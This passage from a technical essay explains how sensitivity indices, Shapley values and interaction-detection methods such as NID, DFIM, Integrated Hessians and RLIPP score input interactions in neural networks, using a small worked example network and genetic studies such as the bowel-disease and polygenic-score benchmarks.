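| Main effect of x3 | 0.5·x3 − 0.25 | −0.25 or 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.2 |
| Interaction of x1 and x2 | A − 0.5 | −0.5 or 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8 |

All other interactions are zero. For example, when x1 and x3 are on and x2 is off, the terms add up to 0.75 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.5, the correct output.

The variances of the terms add up to the variance of y because the terms are uncorrelated. For any two different terms, at least one input appears in one but not the other. When we average their product over that input, the term that contains it averages to zero while the other stays constant, so the product averages to zero.

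### Sobol indices

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, express these variances as shares of the output's variance:

first-order index of xᵢ = variance of fᵢ / variance of y

pairwise index of xᵢ and xⱼ = variance of fᵢⱼ / variance of y

total index of xᵢ = sum of the shares of all terms that include xᵢ

In the example network, the first-order indices of x1, x2 and x3 are 0, 0 and 0.2. The pairwise index of x1 and x2 is 0.8, and the total indices are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. The total indices add up to 1.8 because the interaction counts once for x1 and again for x2.

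Iooss and Prieur (2017) explain in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* that first-order and total indices suit different purposes. A researcher who can measure only one input should look for a high first-order index, which is the average share of the variance that disappears once we know that input. A researcher who wants to drop inputs should look for low total indices, where the total index is the average share of the variance that remains when we know every input except that one. For instance, x1 has a first-order index of zero, but once we know x2 and x3, y can still be either of two values that differ by 1, depending on x1. That gives a variance of 0.25, or 80% of the whole, so dropping x1 because of its first-order index would be a serious mistake.

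Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, calculated all three kinds of index for a network that predicts diabetes from eight measurements. Glucose, body mass index and age had the highest first-order indices. A network retrained on those three and insulin was right about 80% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the full network and 69% for a network trained on the other four. The ranking was therefore useful for choosing inputs. The calculation used 65,536 sample points even for this small network, and Miao and Matveev consider the method impractical for large image networks.

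### Different functions with the same scores

A third way to use the variance is to give each input a Shapley share. Like the Shapley value of a hidden unit, this share is an average over all orders, but it measures the variance explained instead of the network's performance. In the example network, x1 explains nothing if it comes before x2 and 80% of the variance if it comes after, so its share is 0.4. For independent inputs, Owen and Prieur's rule is to divide the variance of each term equally among the inputs in it, which gives shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

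An additive network that computes y = 0.71·x1 + 0.71·x2 + 0.5·x3 provides a comparison with the example network. The weight 0.71 is rounded from √0.5, the value that gives both networks the same output variance.

| Score | Example network, x1 and x2 | Example network, x3 | Additive network, x1 and x2 | Additive network, x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed path products | −1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, all off to all on | 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
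| First-order index | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Total index | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Shapley share | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The two networks have identical Shapley shares, although x1 and x2 affect the output only through their interaction in the first network and don't interact in the second. Rabitti and Borgonovo likewise note in *A Shapley–Owen Index for Interaction Quantification* that Shapley shares for single inputs give no information about interactions.

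The path product of x1 doesn't match its average effect of zero. Integrated gradients make x1 and x2 look irrelevant when all the inputs are on. If x2 is off instead, x1 gets a score of 1, which doesn't show that its effect depends on x2. The first-order index correctly shows that x1 has no main effect but leaves out 80% of the variance. The total index includes that 80%, but an input with a large main effect and no interactions could also have a total index of 0.8.

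Using first-order and total indices together helps. For independent inputs, an input's total index minus its first-order index is the share of the variance due to interactions involving that input. The difference is 0.8 for both x1 and x2, and zero for x3. Since x3 takes part in no interaction, x1 and x2 must interact with each other, but this elimination works only because the network is so small.

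### The partner and the form of an interaction

Suppose a network's four inputs are switches for two staircase lamps, and its output is the number of lamps that are on. Switches x1 and x2 might control one lamp while x3 and x4 control the other, or x1 might be paired with x3 and x2 with x4. In both cases every input has a first-order index of 0, a total index of 0.5 and a Shapley share of 0.25. If we build both networks like the example network, the path products and integrated gradients in the table above also fail to distinguish them. These scores can show that an input takes part in an interaction, but not which input it interacts with.

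A pairwise index shows which two inputs interact, but not how. In the earlier example, one cell needs both processes, P and Q, and the other needs only one of them. If each process works with probability one half, independently of the other, both first-order indices and the pairwise index are 1/3 for each cell. In the cell that needs both, the interaction term is +0.25 when P and Q are in the same state and −0.25 when they differ. In the other cell the signs are reversed, but the pairwise index is calculated from the term's variance, and squaring removes the sign. A biologist looking for a pair of genes to disable together needs that sign, because disabling one gene is already enough in a cell that needs both processes.

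Even pairwise scores can miss an interaction among three inputs. If a lamp has three switches and flipping any one of them always changes it, all the first-order and pairwise indices are zero and the three-way index is 1. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that several other pairwise scores also fail on this function. Some give every pair a score of zero, and others give each pair 1/4 or −1/4, as though the pairs interacted without the third switch. Their proof covers only this function, which is an extreme case because it has no main effects or pairwise terms.

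Scores for individual predictions also fail to show interactions. In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021) compare the functions x1 + x2 + x3 and x1 + 2·x2·x3 for independent inputs that average zero. When all three inputs are 1, both functions equal 3 and all the Shapley values are 1. But raising x2 from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the first function and 2 to the second.

In another of their examples, a university has one department that admits only men and another that admits only women. When a woman applies to the men's department, the Shapley values for her gender and her choice of department are both zero, because each raises the score if it is added first and lowers it by the same amount if it is added second. Yet the rule would have admitted a man with the same application.

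A large set of single-case scores contains more information than their average. In the example network, the Shapley value of x1 is −0.25 at (1, 1, 1) but +0.25 at (1, 0, 1). In an additive network, an input's Shapley value depends only on that input, as long as we average over the other inputs independently, so if cases with the same x1 get different scores for x1, there must be an interaction. To find which input x1 interacts with, we have to compare those scores with the values of the other inputs, and the analysis then uses more than one score per input.

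### Where an interaction can arise

In a structured network, the wiring limits which inputs can interact. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, prove that when the output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, inputs can interact only if some hidden unit receives signals from all of them.

If no hidden unit receives signals from both xᵢ and xⱼ, each unit in the last hidden layer is independent of at least one of these inputs. The units can therefore be split into two groups, one that doesn't depend on xᵢ and one that doesn't depend on xⱼ. The output is then a function without xᵢ plus a function without xⱼ, which is how Liu and colleagues define the absence of an interaction.

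In the example network, x1 and x3 meet only at the output, which adds their signals, so they cannot interact whatever values training gives the allowed weights and biases. The mask also rules out interactions between x2 and x3 and among all three inputs, so only x1 and x2 can interact.

A shared unit isn't enough, because a nonlinearity must also act on the combined signal. The unit h1 receives x1 + x2, which is never negative, so its ReLU changes nothing. The unit h2 receives x1 + x2 − 1, and its ReLU outputs 1 only when both inputs are on. For inputs of 0 or 1, h2 is therefore the product x1·x2, and the whole network computes

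y = x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 + 0.5·x3

The entire interaction arises at h2. The four edges from x1 and x2 into h1 and h2 all have weight 1, so we can't locate the interaction from these weights. The bias of h2 makes it behave differently from h1. Pathway A also receives signals from both inputs, but it only adds them and passes on an existing interaction.

The scores of hidden units can hide an interaction between genes. The output is the sum of A and 0.5·B, so pathways A and B don't interact, and A accounts for 80% of the variance. That score is valid for the pathway, but it would be the same if A's two genes were simply added together and A had the same variance. Whether we find an interaction depends on whether we treat the genes or the pathways as the inputs.

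In DCell, two genes assigned to the same narrow process can interact there. If they share no process below the root, their signals can't interact until they reach the root, after each has merged with the signals of other genes. Suppose one unit receives x1 + x2 and a later unit combines that unit's activation with x3. The activation depends only on the sum, so x1 and x2 must interact with x3 in the same way, even if only one of them does so in the cell. Giving each process several units, as SparseGO does, loosens this restriction.

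If two genes interact in a cell but the catalogue lists no suitable shared process for them, the network may miss the interaction or produce it in a broad process with a misleading name. Finding no interaction between such genes is therefore weak evidence that they don't interact in the cell. In *Neural Interaction Transparency (NIT)*, Tsang et al. deliberately use a training penalty on the number of inputs that can interact, which produces an additive model with a limited set of interactions.

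### Interactions that depend on the output scale

Many networks apply a sigmoid to their final total, called the logit, to turn it into a probability. Because the sigmoid is nonlinear and depends on every input, it can create interactions that the earlier wiring ruled out.

For example, suppose two mutations each add 2 to the logit of a disease, which is −4 without them:

| Mutations | Logit | Probability |
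|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | 0.018 |
| Either one | −2 | 0.119 |
| Both | 0 | 0.500 |

The first mutation raises the probability by 0.10 in a person without the second and by 0.38 in a person with it. If each mutation is present in half of the population, independently of the other, the interaction accounts for 14% of the variance of the probability but none of the variance of the logit. The interaction in the probability also depends on how common the disease is. If the logit without mutations were −2 instead of −4, the first mutation would raise the probability by 0.38 whether or not the person had the second, so there would be no interaction in the probability either.

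Applying a sigmoid to the example network makes x3 interact with the other inputs. Turning x3 on raises the probability by 0.12 when A is 0 and by 0.09 when A is 1. Because A depends on the combination of x1 and x2, this is a three-way interaction. It accounts for only about 0.6% of the variance, so the sigmoid's effect can also be negligible.

The staircase interaction is different. The effect of x1 changes direction depending on x2, and no increasing function of the output can remove that.

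Miao and Matveev's diabetes network ends in a sigmoid, so some of the interaction they measured in its output may come from the sigmoid. *Decoding the genomic symphony* (Bracher-Smith and Escott-Price, 2025) distinguishes interactions that affect a measured quantity from those that affect the odds of a disease. I would calculate the indices on the logit to learn how a network combines genes, and on the probability to estimate how much a second mutation changes a patient's risk. Anyone claiming that two genes interact should specify the scale.

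### Correlated inputs

The decomposition used so far requires independent inputs. But genes are often active together, and people tend to inherit neighbouring genetic markers together. When inputs are correlated, even a plain sum can appear to contain an interaction.

Suppose y = x1 + x2, where both inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. If x1 is 1, then x2 averages 0.5, so y averages 1.5. A formula that Owen and Prieur discuss therefore gives main effects of 1.5·x1 and 1.5·x2. These add up to 1.5·y, so the formula includes an "interaction" of −0.5·(x1 + x2) to bring the total back to y. The variances of the three terms add up to 5.25, but the variance of y is 3.

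The Sobol indices of this sum also become hard to interpret. Each input has a first-order index of 0.75 and a total index of 0.25, so the difference between them no longer measures interaction. The pairwise index is 1 − 0.75 − 0.75 = −0.5, which can't be a share of variance. Other definitions of the terms exist, but Iooss and Prieur point out that none gives a single agreed decomposition for correlated inputs. *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* also reports that first-order and total effects can mislead then, even when used together.

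Shapley shares are never negative and still add up to 1, which is why Owen and Prieur recommend them. However, they can give credit to an input that the network ignores. If y = x1 and the correlation between x1 and x2 is 0.8, then x2 gets 0.8²/2 = 32% of the credit, even though every edge from x2 could have weight zero. That is reasonable if importance means information about the output, but misleading if the aim is to find out which inputs the network uses. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) adds that Shapley shares can't separate interaction from correlation.

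We can instead sample the inputs independently even though they are correlated in the data. The decomposition is then unique again, and it describes how the network responds to each input. But it gives weight to combinations that are rare or impossible in reality. If x1 and x2 in the example network are equal in 90% of real cases, their interaction accounts for 59% of the variance across all real cases, compared with 80% under independent sampling.

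Missing combinations are a more serious problem. Owen and Prieur consider data that contain only (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The interaction between two such inputs depends on

y(1, 1) − y(1, 0) − y(0, 1) + y(0, 0)

and the data never include the first of these cases. If no strain in a training set lacks both of two genes, the network's prediction for the double deletion is a guess, and so is any interaction we calculate from it.

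### When one score is enough

One objection is that a single score does no harm if the effects are nearly additive. Kumar and colleagues agree that Shapley values are easy to interpret when each input contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others. If the inputs are also independent, the first-order index, the total index and the Shapley share are equal. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) makes a similar point about language models, where Shapley values approximate the output well if the effects are additive but miss joint effects otherwise. In genetics, Bracher-Smith and Escott-Price report that additive scores predict brain disorders about as well as machine learning does, so the objection may often be right.

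When the inputs are independent, subtracting the sum of the first-order indices from 1 gives the share of the variance that comes from interactions of all orders. For the example network this share is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so ranking by main effects would be useless. If it were 0.02, main effects would account for 98% of the variance, and one score per input would probably be enough to describe the population.

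Adding separate effects might still give the wrong answer for particular people. Suppose two mutations occur independently, each in 1% of people. Either one alone adds 1 to a measure of harm, but together they add 3 instead of 2. The interaction accounts for only about 0.5% of the variance, because just one person in 10,000 has both mutations. For that person, adding the two separate effects would miss a third of the harm.

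## Methods that score interactions, and how they compare

Interaction scores rank pairs of inputs, and even a modest data set contains many pairs. In *Detecting genetic interactions with visible neural networks*, van Hilten, Melograna and colleagues (2025) studied inflammatory bowel disease by looking for interactions among 38,825 genetic variants, which form about 754 million pairs. They trained a visible neural network and used four methods to find the interactions it had learned, rather than testing every pair. One method needs only the network's weights, while the other three run the network on data.

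### Neural Interaction Detection

Tsang, Cheng and Liu developed Neural Interaction Detection (NID) from their result that two inputs can interact only if some hidden unit receives signals from both. As Minotto, Hobæk Haff and colleagues (2025) explain in *Detecting statistical interactions in immune receptor data*, the calculation starts in the first hidden layer. For each unit k, take the smaller of the two inputs' weights, ignoring signs. Multiply it by zₖ, the sum of the absolute path products from that unit to the output. Then add up the results:

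NID score of i and j = Σₖ min(|wₖᵢ|, |wₖⱼ|) · zₖ

The formula uses the minimum because a unit with weights of 10 and 0 doesn't combine its two inputs. Tsang and colleagues tried several kinds of average, and the minimum worked best.

In the example network, the pair x1 and x2 scores min(1, 1) × 1 = 1 at h1 and min(1, 1) × 2 = 2 at h2, a total of 3. Pairs that include x3 score 0 because no hidden unit receives both inputs. The ranking is right, but h1 shouldn't contribute to the score, since on these inputs it only adds x1 and x2. Replacing h1 with two units, one for each input, would lower the score to 2 without changing the output.

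NID can also report an interaction that doesn't exist. If we change the bias of h2 from −1 to 0, h2 also just adds its inputs, and the network computes −x1 − x2 + 0.5·x3. No interaction remains, but the score is still 3 because the formula doesn't include biases.

NID avoids one serious problem with single edge weights, which change when a hidden unit is rescaled. Rescaling multiplies the unit's incoming weights by c and divides zₖ by c, so the NID score stays the same. The inputs still need to be on a common scale, because recording x1 in milligrams instead of grams would reduce the score from 3 to 0.003. Strong main effects can also make the score misleading, since two inputs with large separate effects may have large weights into the same unit. One remedy is to train a separate part of the network for main effects, which leaves the hidden units free to represent interactions.

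Using the minimum also makes the search fast. At any unit, the best pair is the two inputs with the largest weights, the best triple is the three with the largest weights, and so on, so sorting the weights once gives one candidate of each size. But Minotto and colleagues point out that the first hidden layer must then be wide enough for every real interaction to rank first at some unit. This could be a problem in a visible neural network that has only a few units for each gene. Applying NID only at the gene units also gives a score of 0 to two variants that are first combined in a higher layer.

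### Deep Feature Interaction Maps

Greenside and colleagues introduced Deep Feature Interaction Maps (DFIM) in 2018 for networks that read DNA sequences. The method changes one input and records how the attributions of the other inputs change. It computes the attributions with DeepLIFT, which compares the network's output with its output for a reference input and divides the difference among the inputs.

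Suppose x2 and x3 are on in the example network, x1 is off, and the reference case has all three inputs off. The activation of h2 is 0, as in the reference case, so x2 gets an attribution of 1 through h1 and nothing through h2. When x1 is also on, the multiplier of h2 is 1/2, as in the earlier DeepLIFT calculation, so the attribution of x2 is 1 − 2 × 1/2 = 0. Turning x1 on therefore changes the attribution of x2 by −1 but leaves that of x3 at 0.5. Unlike NID, DFIM attributes none of the interaction to h1, because the multiplier of h1 is 1 whether x1 is on or off.

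If x2 is off, however, it doesn't differ from the reference, so its attribution is 0 both before and after we flip x1. We can't detect the interaction from such a case, so we need to average the size of the change over many cases.

One DeepLIFT calculation gives the attributions of all the inputs, so two calculations are enough to compare one perturbed input with every other input. Van Hilten and colleagues perturbed only the 100 variants with the highest DeepLIFT scores and recorded the partner whose attribution changed most for each one. This saves a lot of computation, but the interactions the method can find then depend on a ranking of single variants.

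### Integrated and Expected Hessians

PathExplain, by Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, measures how much one input changes the slope of the output with respect to another. This is the second derivative ∂²y/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, and the table of these derivatives is the Hessian. The derivative is 1 everywhere for y = x₁·x₂ and always 0 for a sum of functions of single inputs.

The method applies integrated gradients twice. The first application gives the attribution of input i, and the second divides that attribution among all the inputs. For two different inputs, the result is:

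Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′)(xⱼ − xⱼ′) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²F(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

Here x′ is the baseline, and α and β each run from 0 to 1. This version is called Integrated Hessians. Expected Hessians, which the bowel disease study used, averages the score over many baselines drawn from the data.

In a ReLU network, however, the second derivatives are zero except at the bends, where they don't exist. If a computer evaluates the formula at sample points in such a network, it will get zero for every pair. The usual solution is to replace each ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve:

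softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^(kz)) / k

For large k this is almost a ReLU, but the bend is now a narrow region of high curvature. If we smooth the example network this way and go from all inputs off to all inputs on, the score of x1 and x2 approaches −0.35 as k grows. With a smaller k, the curve also bends noticeably at h1 near the baseline, which creates a small false interaction. With a very large k, the curved region is so narrow that the sample points may miss it.

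Ranking interactions over a whole data set also requires choosing how to average these signed scores. Cui, Marttinen and Kaski (2020), in *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared three ways of averaging the Hessian. As with the scores for hidden units, averaging before removing the sign can cancel real effects, while removing the sign first adds up the noise. Their compromise is to group similar cases, average within each group, remove the signs and then average over the groups.

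They tested for false interactions by shuffling the outcomes of three data sets, which left no real interactions to find. Their network gives every score a 95% interval, so about 5% of pairs should look significant by chance. The results were:

| Data | Average first | Average within groups | Remove signs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 1.5% | 9.7% | 100% |
| Bike rentals | 1.7% | 4.2% | 21% |
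| Energy use of buildings | 1.3% | 5.1% | 8.9% |

Cui and colleagues also simulated data with eight inputs and seven interacting pairs. On the same trained network, the grouped Hessian detected the true pairs at lower signal-to-noise ratios than NID did. They object that a more accurate network doesn't guarantee more accurate NID scores, and they prove that the network's prediction error bounds the error of their own score. That bound can't hold for plain ReLU networks, because they can approximate x1·x2 arbitrarily closely and still have second derivatives of zero almost everywhere.

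### Relative local improvement in predictive power

Relative local improvement in predictive power (RLIPP), a score used with DCell, is meant to find the hidden units where interactions arise. It compares two linear regressions that predict the outcome, one from a unit's activation and the other from the unit's inputs. The regression on the inputs will do at least as well if the unit merely adds them up, but the regression on the activation can do better if the unit's nonlinearity creates a useful combination.

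The published version by van Hilten and colleagues is

RLIPP = (R² of the unit − R² of its inputs) / R² of the unit

where R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the regression explains, adjusted for the number of predictors. In their 2024 preprint, the denominator is the R² of the inputs instead, which fails on the example network. A explains 80% of the variance of y, while x1 and x2 explain none of it in a linear regression. If we count x1 and x2 as A's inputs, the preprint's formula divides by zero and the published formula gives 1. The published formula has the same problem at h1, which combines the two inputs but has no linear relationship with y, so its score is 0/0.

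RLIPP also depends on the choice of inputs. In the example network, A's direct inputs are h1 and h2. Together they explain the same 80%, so A's RLIPP is 0. This is correct, because the interaction arises at h2 and A only passes it on.

When both R² values are positive, the two formulas rank units identically because both depend only on the ratio of these values. A unit that raises R² from 0.001 to 0.01 therefore ranks above one that raises it from 0.3 to 0.6. RLIPP doesn't identify the interacting pair, and it can be positive without any interaction. For example, if a variant has an effect only in people with two copies, a unit can improve the prediction by responding nonlinearly to that variant alone.

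The table compares the four methods on the example network and on the version without an interaction, where the bias of h2 is 0.

| Score | Example network | Version without an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| NID, x1 and x2 | 3 | 3 |
| DFIM, change in x2's attribution when x1 turns on and x2 is on | −1 | 0 |
| Integrated Hessians, x1 and x2, all off to all on | −0.35 | 0 |
| RLIPP of A, with x1 and x2 as its inputs | 1 | 0 |

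### Tests with known interactions

To compare the methods on trained networks, van Hilten and colleagues simulated genetic data with two programs. GAMETES produced data sets with 25 to 1,000 variants and 3,000 or 12,000 people, in which two variants affect the disease only through their interaction. EpiGEN produced more realistic data in 384 simulations with four kinds of interaction, and 288 of these also had main effects.

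They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of proposed pairs that are real, recall is the share of real pairs that the method proposes, and a perfect ranking has an area of 1. For GAMETES they analysed the 142 of 280 runs in which both versions of the network predicted better than guessing. The average areas were:

| Method | All analysed runs | Networks with a prediction score of at least 0.6 |
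|---|---|---|
| DFIM | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| PathExplain | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| NID | 0.63 | 0.89 |

Even networks that predicted only moderately better than guessing, which scores 0.5, gave nearly perfect rankings. A network that has learned nothing will still score slightly above 0.5 about half the time, which may be why the averages in the first column are so much lower. The main obstacle was getting the network to learn the interaction. Once it had, all three methods could usually find the pair.

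Classical methods did better than the networks on these data. MB-MDR, which tests every pair of variants directly, beat the network methods in most of the GAMETES simulations. Epiblaster ranks all pairs by a quick correlation-based measure, then tests the best ones by regression. Its area under the curve averaged 0.80 over all the simulations, apparently including those where the networks had failed. This is not very surprising, because these methods search specifically for pairs, while a network is trained only to predict the disease.

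The results changed with the more complicated EpiGEN data. LightGBM was the best method overall. It builds many small decision trees and can score the pairs of variants they use. NID was the best of the network methods in most of these simulations, although one might expect main effects to mislead it. MB-MDR and Epiblaster couldn't detect one of the four kinds of interaction, the kind in which the effects multiply.

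All methods performed poorly on joint-recessive interactions, where only people with two copies of both variants have a higher risk. If 30% of the copies of each gene carry its variant, only 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, of people are in that group. MB-MDR did best, with an area of 0.39. Main effects also made a network's accuracy a less reliable guide to whether the methods would find the interacting pair. For the same prediction score, they generally found it less often than in GAMETES, because the network could predict well from the main effects without learning the interaction.

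The networks predicted much worse when the two interacting GAMETES variants were in different genes. This is because the mask connects each variant only to its own gene. If the gene units then go straight to the final sum, variants in different genes can't interact before the output's sigmoid. GAMETES data have no main effects for such a sum to use, so the network has nothing to learn. Performance dropped less in EpiGEN, possibly because those data do have main effects. In the bowel disease data, van Hilten and colleagues also tried connecting variants to shared pathways. The network predicted about as well and could now represent interactions between genes.

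### One variant in 99 of 100 pairs

The bowel disease data came from 32,622 patients and 33,658 people without the disease. One version of the network took the number of copies of each variant as a single input and scored 0.79 on new cases. A second version scored 0.76 using one-hot encoding, which gives each variant three inputs, one for each possible number of copies. NID, DFIM and PathExplain each produced a list of top pairs from each network, for six lists in total, and LightGBM produced a seventh.

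On the one-hot network, a single variant appeared in 99 of DFIM's top 100 pairs, and a different variant appeared in all of PathExplain's. With the other encoding, the most common variants appeared in only 24 and 26 pairs. When every pair contains the same variant, the list is closer to a ranking of that variant's partners than to a list of 100 separate interactions. DFIM may produce such lists because it records absolute changes in attribution. A small proportional change in a very large attribution can exceed any change in the other variants' attributions, whichever variant we perturb.

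The researchers then used a standard regression to test the top 100 pairs from each of the seven lists in people outside the training set. Of at most 700 different pairs, seven passed after correction for the number of tests, and two would also have passed the much stricter threshold used in whole-genome studies. This is useful independent evidence, though few pairs passed. Van Hilten and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same disease that compared sparse networks with linear models and found no convincing proof of interactions.

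Many of the top variants, particularly those in the genes *NOD2* and *IL23R*, were already known to affect Crohn's disease. Their high ranks are weak evidence of interactions, because geneticists usually discover such variants through their main effects. Of the top 100 variants in LightGBM's ordinary single-variant ranking, 62 had known links to the disease, compared with 55 in its interaction ranking and 23 and 24 in the two NID rankings.

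The study also looked for groups of three variants in which all three pairs ranked highly, and treated them as likely three-way interactions. NID produced 81 and 71 such groups on the two networks, while PathExplain produced two. But NID tends to produce these groups automatically, because if three variants have the three largest weights into one unit, all three pairs score highly at that unit whether or not there is a three-way interaction. Even when all three pairwise interactions are real, there may be no three-way interaction, as in the function x1·x2 + x1·x3 + x2·x3.

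### Finding the variants before the pairs

DFIM and PathExplain can find an interacting pair only if at least one of its variants ranks highly on its own. Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, measured how often that happens. They trained fully connected networks to predict height from more than half a million variants in about 300,000 people. They added 400 artificial variants to the real ones, each related to height in a known way. Of these, 100 interacted in 50 pairs and had almost no effect individually.

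They then ranked all the variants by several attribution scores and counted how many planted variants were in the top 1%:

| Score | Additive | Dominant | Recessive | Interacting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 100% | 99% | 15% | 20% |
| Integrated gradients | 100% | 39% | 1% | 20% |
| Integrated gradients, averaged over noisy inputs | 100% | 99% | 24% | 21% |
| Regression on one variant at a time | 100% | 83% | 0% | 0% |

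Each copy of an additive variant adds the same effect, a dominant variant has its full effect with a single copy, and a recessive one needs two copies. A random ranking would put 1% of the planted variants in the top 1%, so the networks had learned something about the interactions that one-variant regression missed. But the scores missed four fifths of the interacting variants. In the bowel disease study, the 100 variants that DFIM and PathExplain started from were only the top 0.26%. If its networks behaved similarly, this step would have lost most interactions without main effects.

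DeepLIFT and a fourth method also found about 20% of the interacting variants, and averaging over noisy inputs made almost no difference. Such different scores most likely reached the same limit because the network had learned only some of the interactions, so the scores may not be the main problem. That would fit the GAMETES results, where finding the right pair depended heavily on how well the network predicted.

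Reynolds and Pan also gave the network a shuffled copy of every variant to estimate how many of the top-ranked real variants were false leads. Of the real variants in the top 1%, they estimated that 92% were informative when ranked by the raw gradient, compared with 77% when ranked by integrated gradients. A perfect result on this benchmark would identify the variants that take part in interactions, but not which of them interact with each other.

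### How much nonlinearity genetic data contain

A network can find a convincing interaction that has no biological basis. Suppose nobody measured the variant that causes a disease, but people who carry it usually carry a particular combination of two neighbouring variants that were measured. The combination predicts the disease better than the two variants do separately, and a network will learn an interaction between them. Kelemen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores*, call this a joint tagging effect. They mention an earlier study that reported many interactions affecting gene activity, which later turned out to be false positives of this kind.

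To measure how much real nonlinearity there is, they trained each network twice, once normally and once without activation functions, which makes it linear. They also weighted the inputs by the coefficients of a standard polygenic score, a weighted sum of variants that already accounts for correlations between neighbours. This reduces what a network can gain from joint tagging. They first tried the method on simulated traits for 125,000 real people:

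| Simulated trait | Inputs | Advantage of the nonlinear network |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, all causal variants measured | Unweighted | 3.7% |
| Additive, some causal variants missing | Unweighted | 1.6% |
| Additive, some causal variants missing | Weighted | 0.2% |
| One third interactions | Weighted | 2.8% |
| Two thirds interactions | Weighted | 9.4% |
| All interactions | Weighted | 9.5% |

The advantage is the difference in r² (the share of variance explained) as a percentage of the standard score's r². The nonlinear network had an advantage even for purely additive traits, so better prediction than a linear network does not prove that genes interact.

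On real traits, with weighted inputs, the median advantage was 6.9% with genetic inputs alone and 3.8% with environmental inputs added. But with genetic inputs alone, the nonlinear networks reached only about 93% of the standard score's r². Kelemen and colleagues conclude that nonlinear effects are small and that networks currently offer little benefit for polygenic scores.

That conclusion is fair for prediction, but the simulations suggest caution about the biology. A linear model can capture much of the variation that interactions produce, so even a simulated trait made entirely of four-way interactions gave an advantage of only 9.5%. The 6.9% advantage on real traits falls between those for simulated traits with one third and two thirds interactions. This comparison is rough, because real traits may not resemble the simulated ones, and recessive effects of single variants could also contribute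 to the advantage. Of the 28 real traits, 21 were cancers, which may not be typical.

Joint tagging is a particular concern for visible neural networks because a gene unit usually combines neighbouring variants, which are the most likely to mark an unmeasured variant together. The regression test in the bowel disease study doesn't rule out joint tagging, since the effect would also appear in people outside the training set. Tagging seems a less likely explanation for the *NOD2* variants, which geneticists consider causes of the disease in their own right, than for pairs of nearby variants without a known function.

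### Weights as a source of candidates

NID has also done well outside visible neural networks. Minotto and colleagues compared it with six statistical methods on simulated antibodies. Each antibody was a chain of 15 amino acids, and a particular pair of them largely determined whether it would bind to a foreign molecule. Most of the methods, including NID, ranked the true pair first in more than 80 of 100 data sets, even when each data set had only 1,000 sequences. NID was about ten times faster than most of the others and one of only two methods that could handle 100,000 sequences in a reasonable time.

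The task was fairly easy because the interaction was eight times as strong as any main effect. When Minotto and colleagues weakened the interaction to the strength of a main effect, one of the statistical methods ranked the true pair first in 12 of 100 data sets, down from 91. They report a similar pattern for the other methods.

NID was also weaker than the best methods at finding interactions of three amino acids. At any unit, a triple's score is its smallest weight times zₖ, so it cannot exceed the score of the best pair within the triple. NID therefore tends to find part of a three-way interaction instead of the whole.

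On 45,361 real antibody sequences, a regression's prediction score rose only from 0.88 to 0.89 when it included the interactions the methods had found. Several methods independently found the same 14 pairs, so some of these interactions may well be real despite the small improvement.

These results justify a limited use of weights. NID uses only what the network learned in training, yet it came fairly close to DFIM and PathExplain on GAMETES and beat them in most of the EpiGEN simulations. Both studies penalized the absolute size of the weights during training, which probably helped NID by pushing unnecessary weights toward zero.

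A single edge weight can't show which inputs interact, because all the first-layer edges in the example network have the same weight whether or not they take part in the interaction. NID combines the weights of two edges that meet at the same unit with the weights on the paths from that unit to the output. It can only identify candidate pairs, because the biases and the data determine whether the unit creates an interaction.

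We can check a proposed pair by computing the difference given earlier, y(1, 1) − y(1, 0) − y(0, 1) + y(0, 0), with the other inputs held fixed. This takes four runs of the network for each case. For x1 and x2, the result is −2 in the example network and 0 in the version where h2 only adds its inputs, although NID gives the pair a score of 3 in both networks.

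## Architectures designed so that their weights can be read

The methods so far try to interpret the weights of a given architecture after training. We can instead choose an architecture in which a weight, or a small set of weights, has a fixed meaning. Reading weights is most justified here, because a suitable design can remove some of the problems caused by arbitrary scales, bends and cancelling paths.

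### One curve per input

An additive network sums one small network per input:

y = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + …

Each small network has one input and one output, so we can plot it as a curve and don't need to interpret its edge weights, which are still hard to read. Changing x₁ from a to b changes y by exactly f₁(b) − f₁(a), whatever the other inputs are, so the plot contains every result that a sensitivity analysis of x₁ could give. Rescaling the hidden units doesn't change the curve. If the network ends in a sigmoid, all this is true of the logit but not of the probability.

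An additive network can't represent interactions, so its best approximation to the example network is y = 0.5 + 0.5·x3, with flat curves for x1 and x2. The usual remedy is to add a function of two inputs for each of a few chosen pairs, which we can plot as a surface. Adding one such function for x1 and x2 makes the fit exact. We still have to choose the pairs, perhaps with a method such as NID.

Pair functions also make the curves ambiguous. Adding x1 to its own curve and subtracting it from the pair function changes no prediction. The curve for x1 would then rise by 1, although the average effect of x1 is zero. To prevent this, we can require each pair function to average zero over each of its inputs, as the interaction terms did in the earlier decomposition. This rule doesn't help with correlated inputs. If two genes always have the same value in the data, training can divide their joint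 effect between the two curves in any way.

### D-LIM

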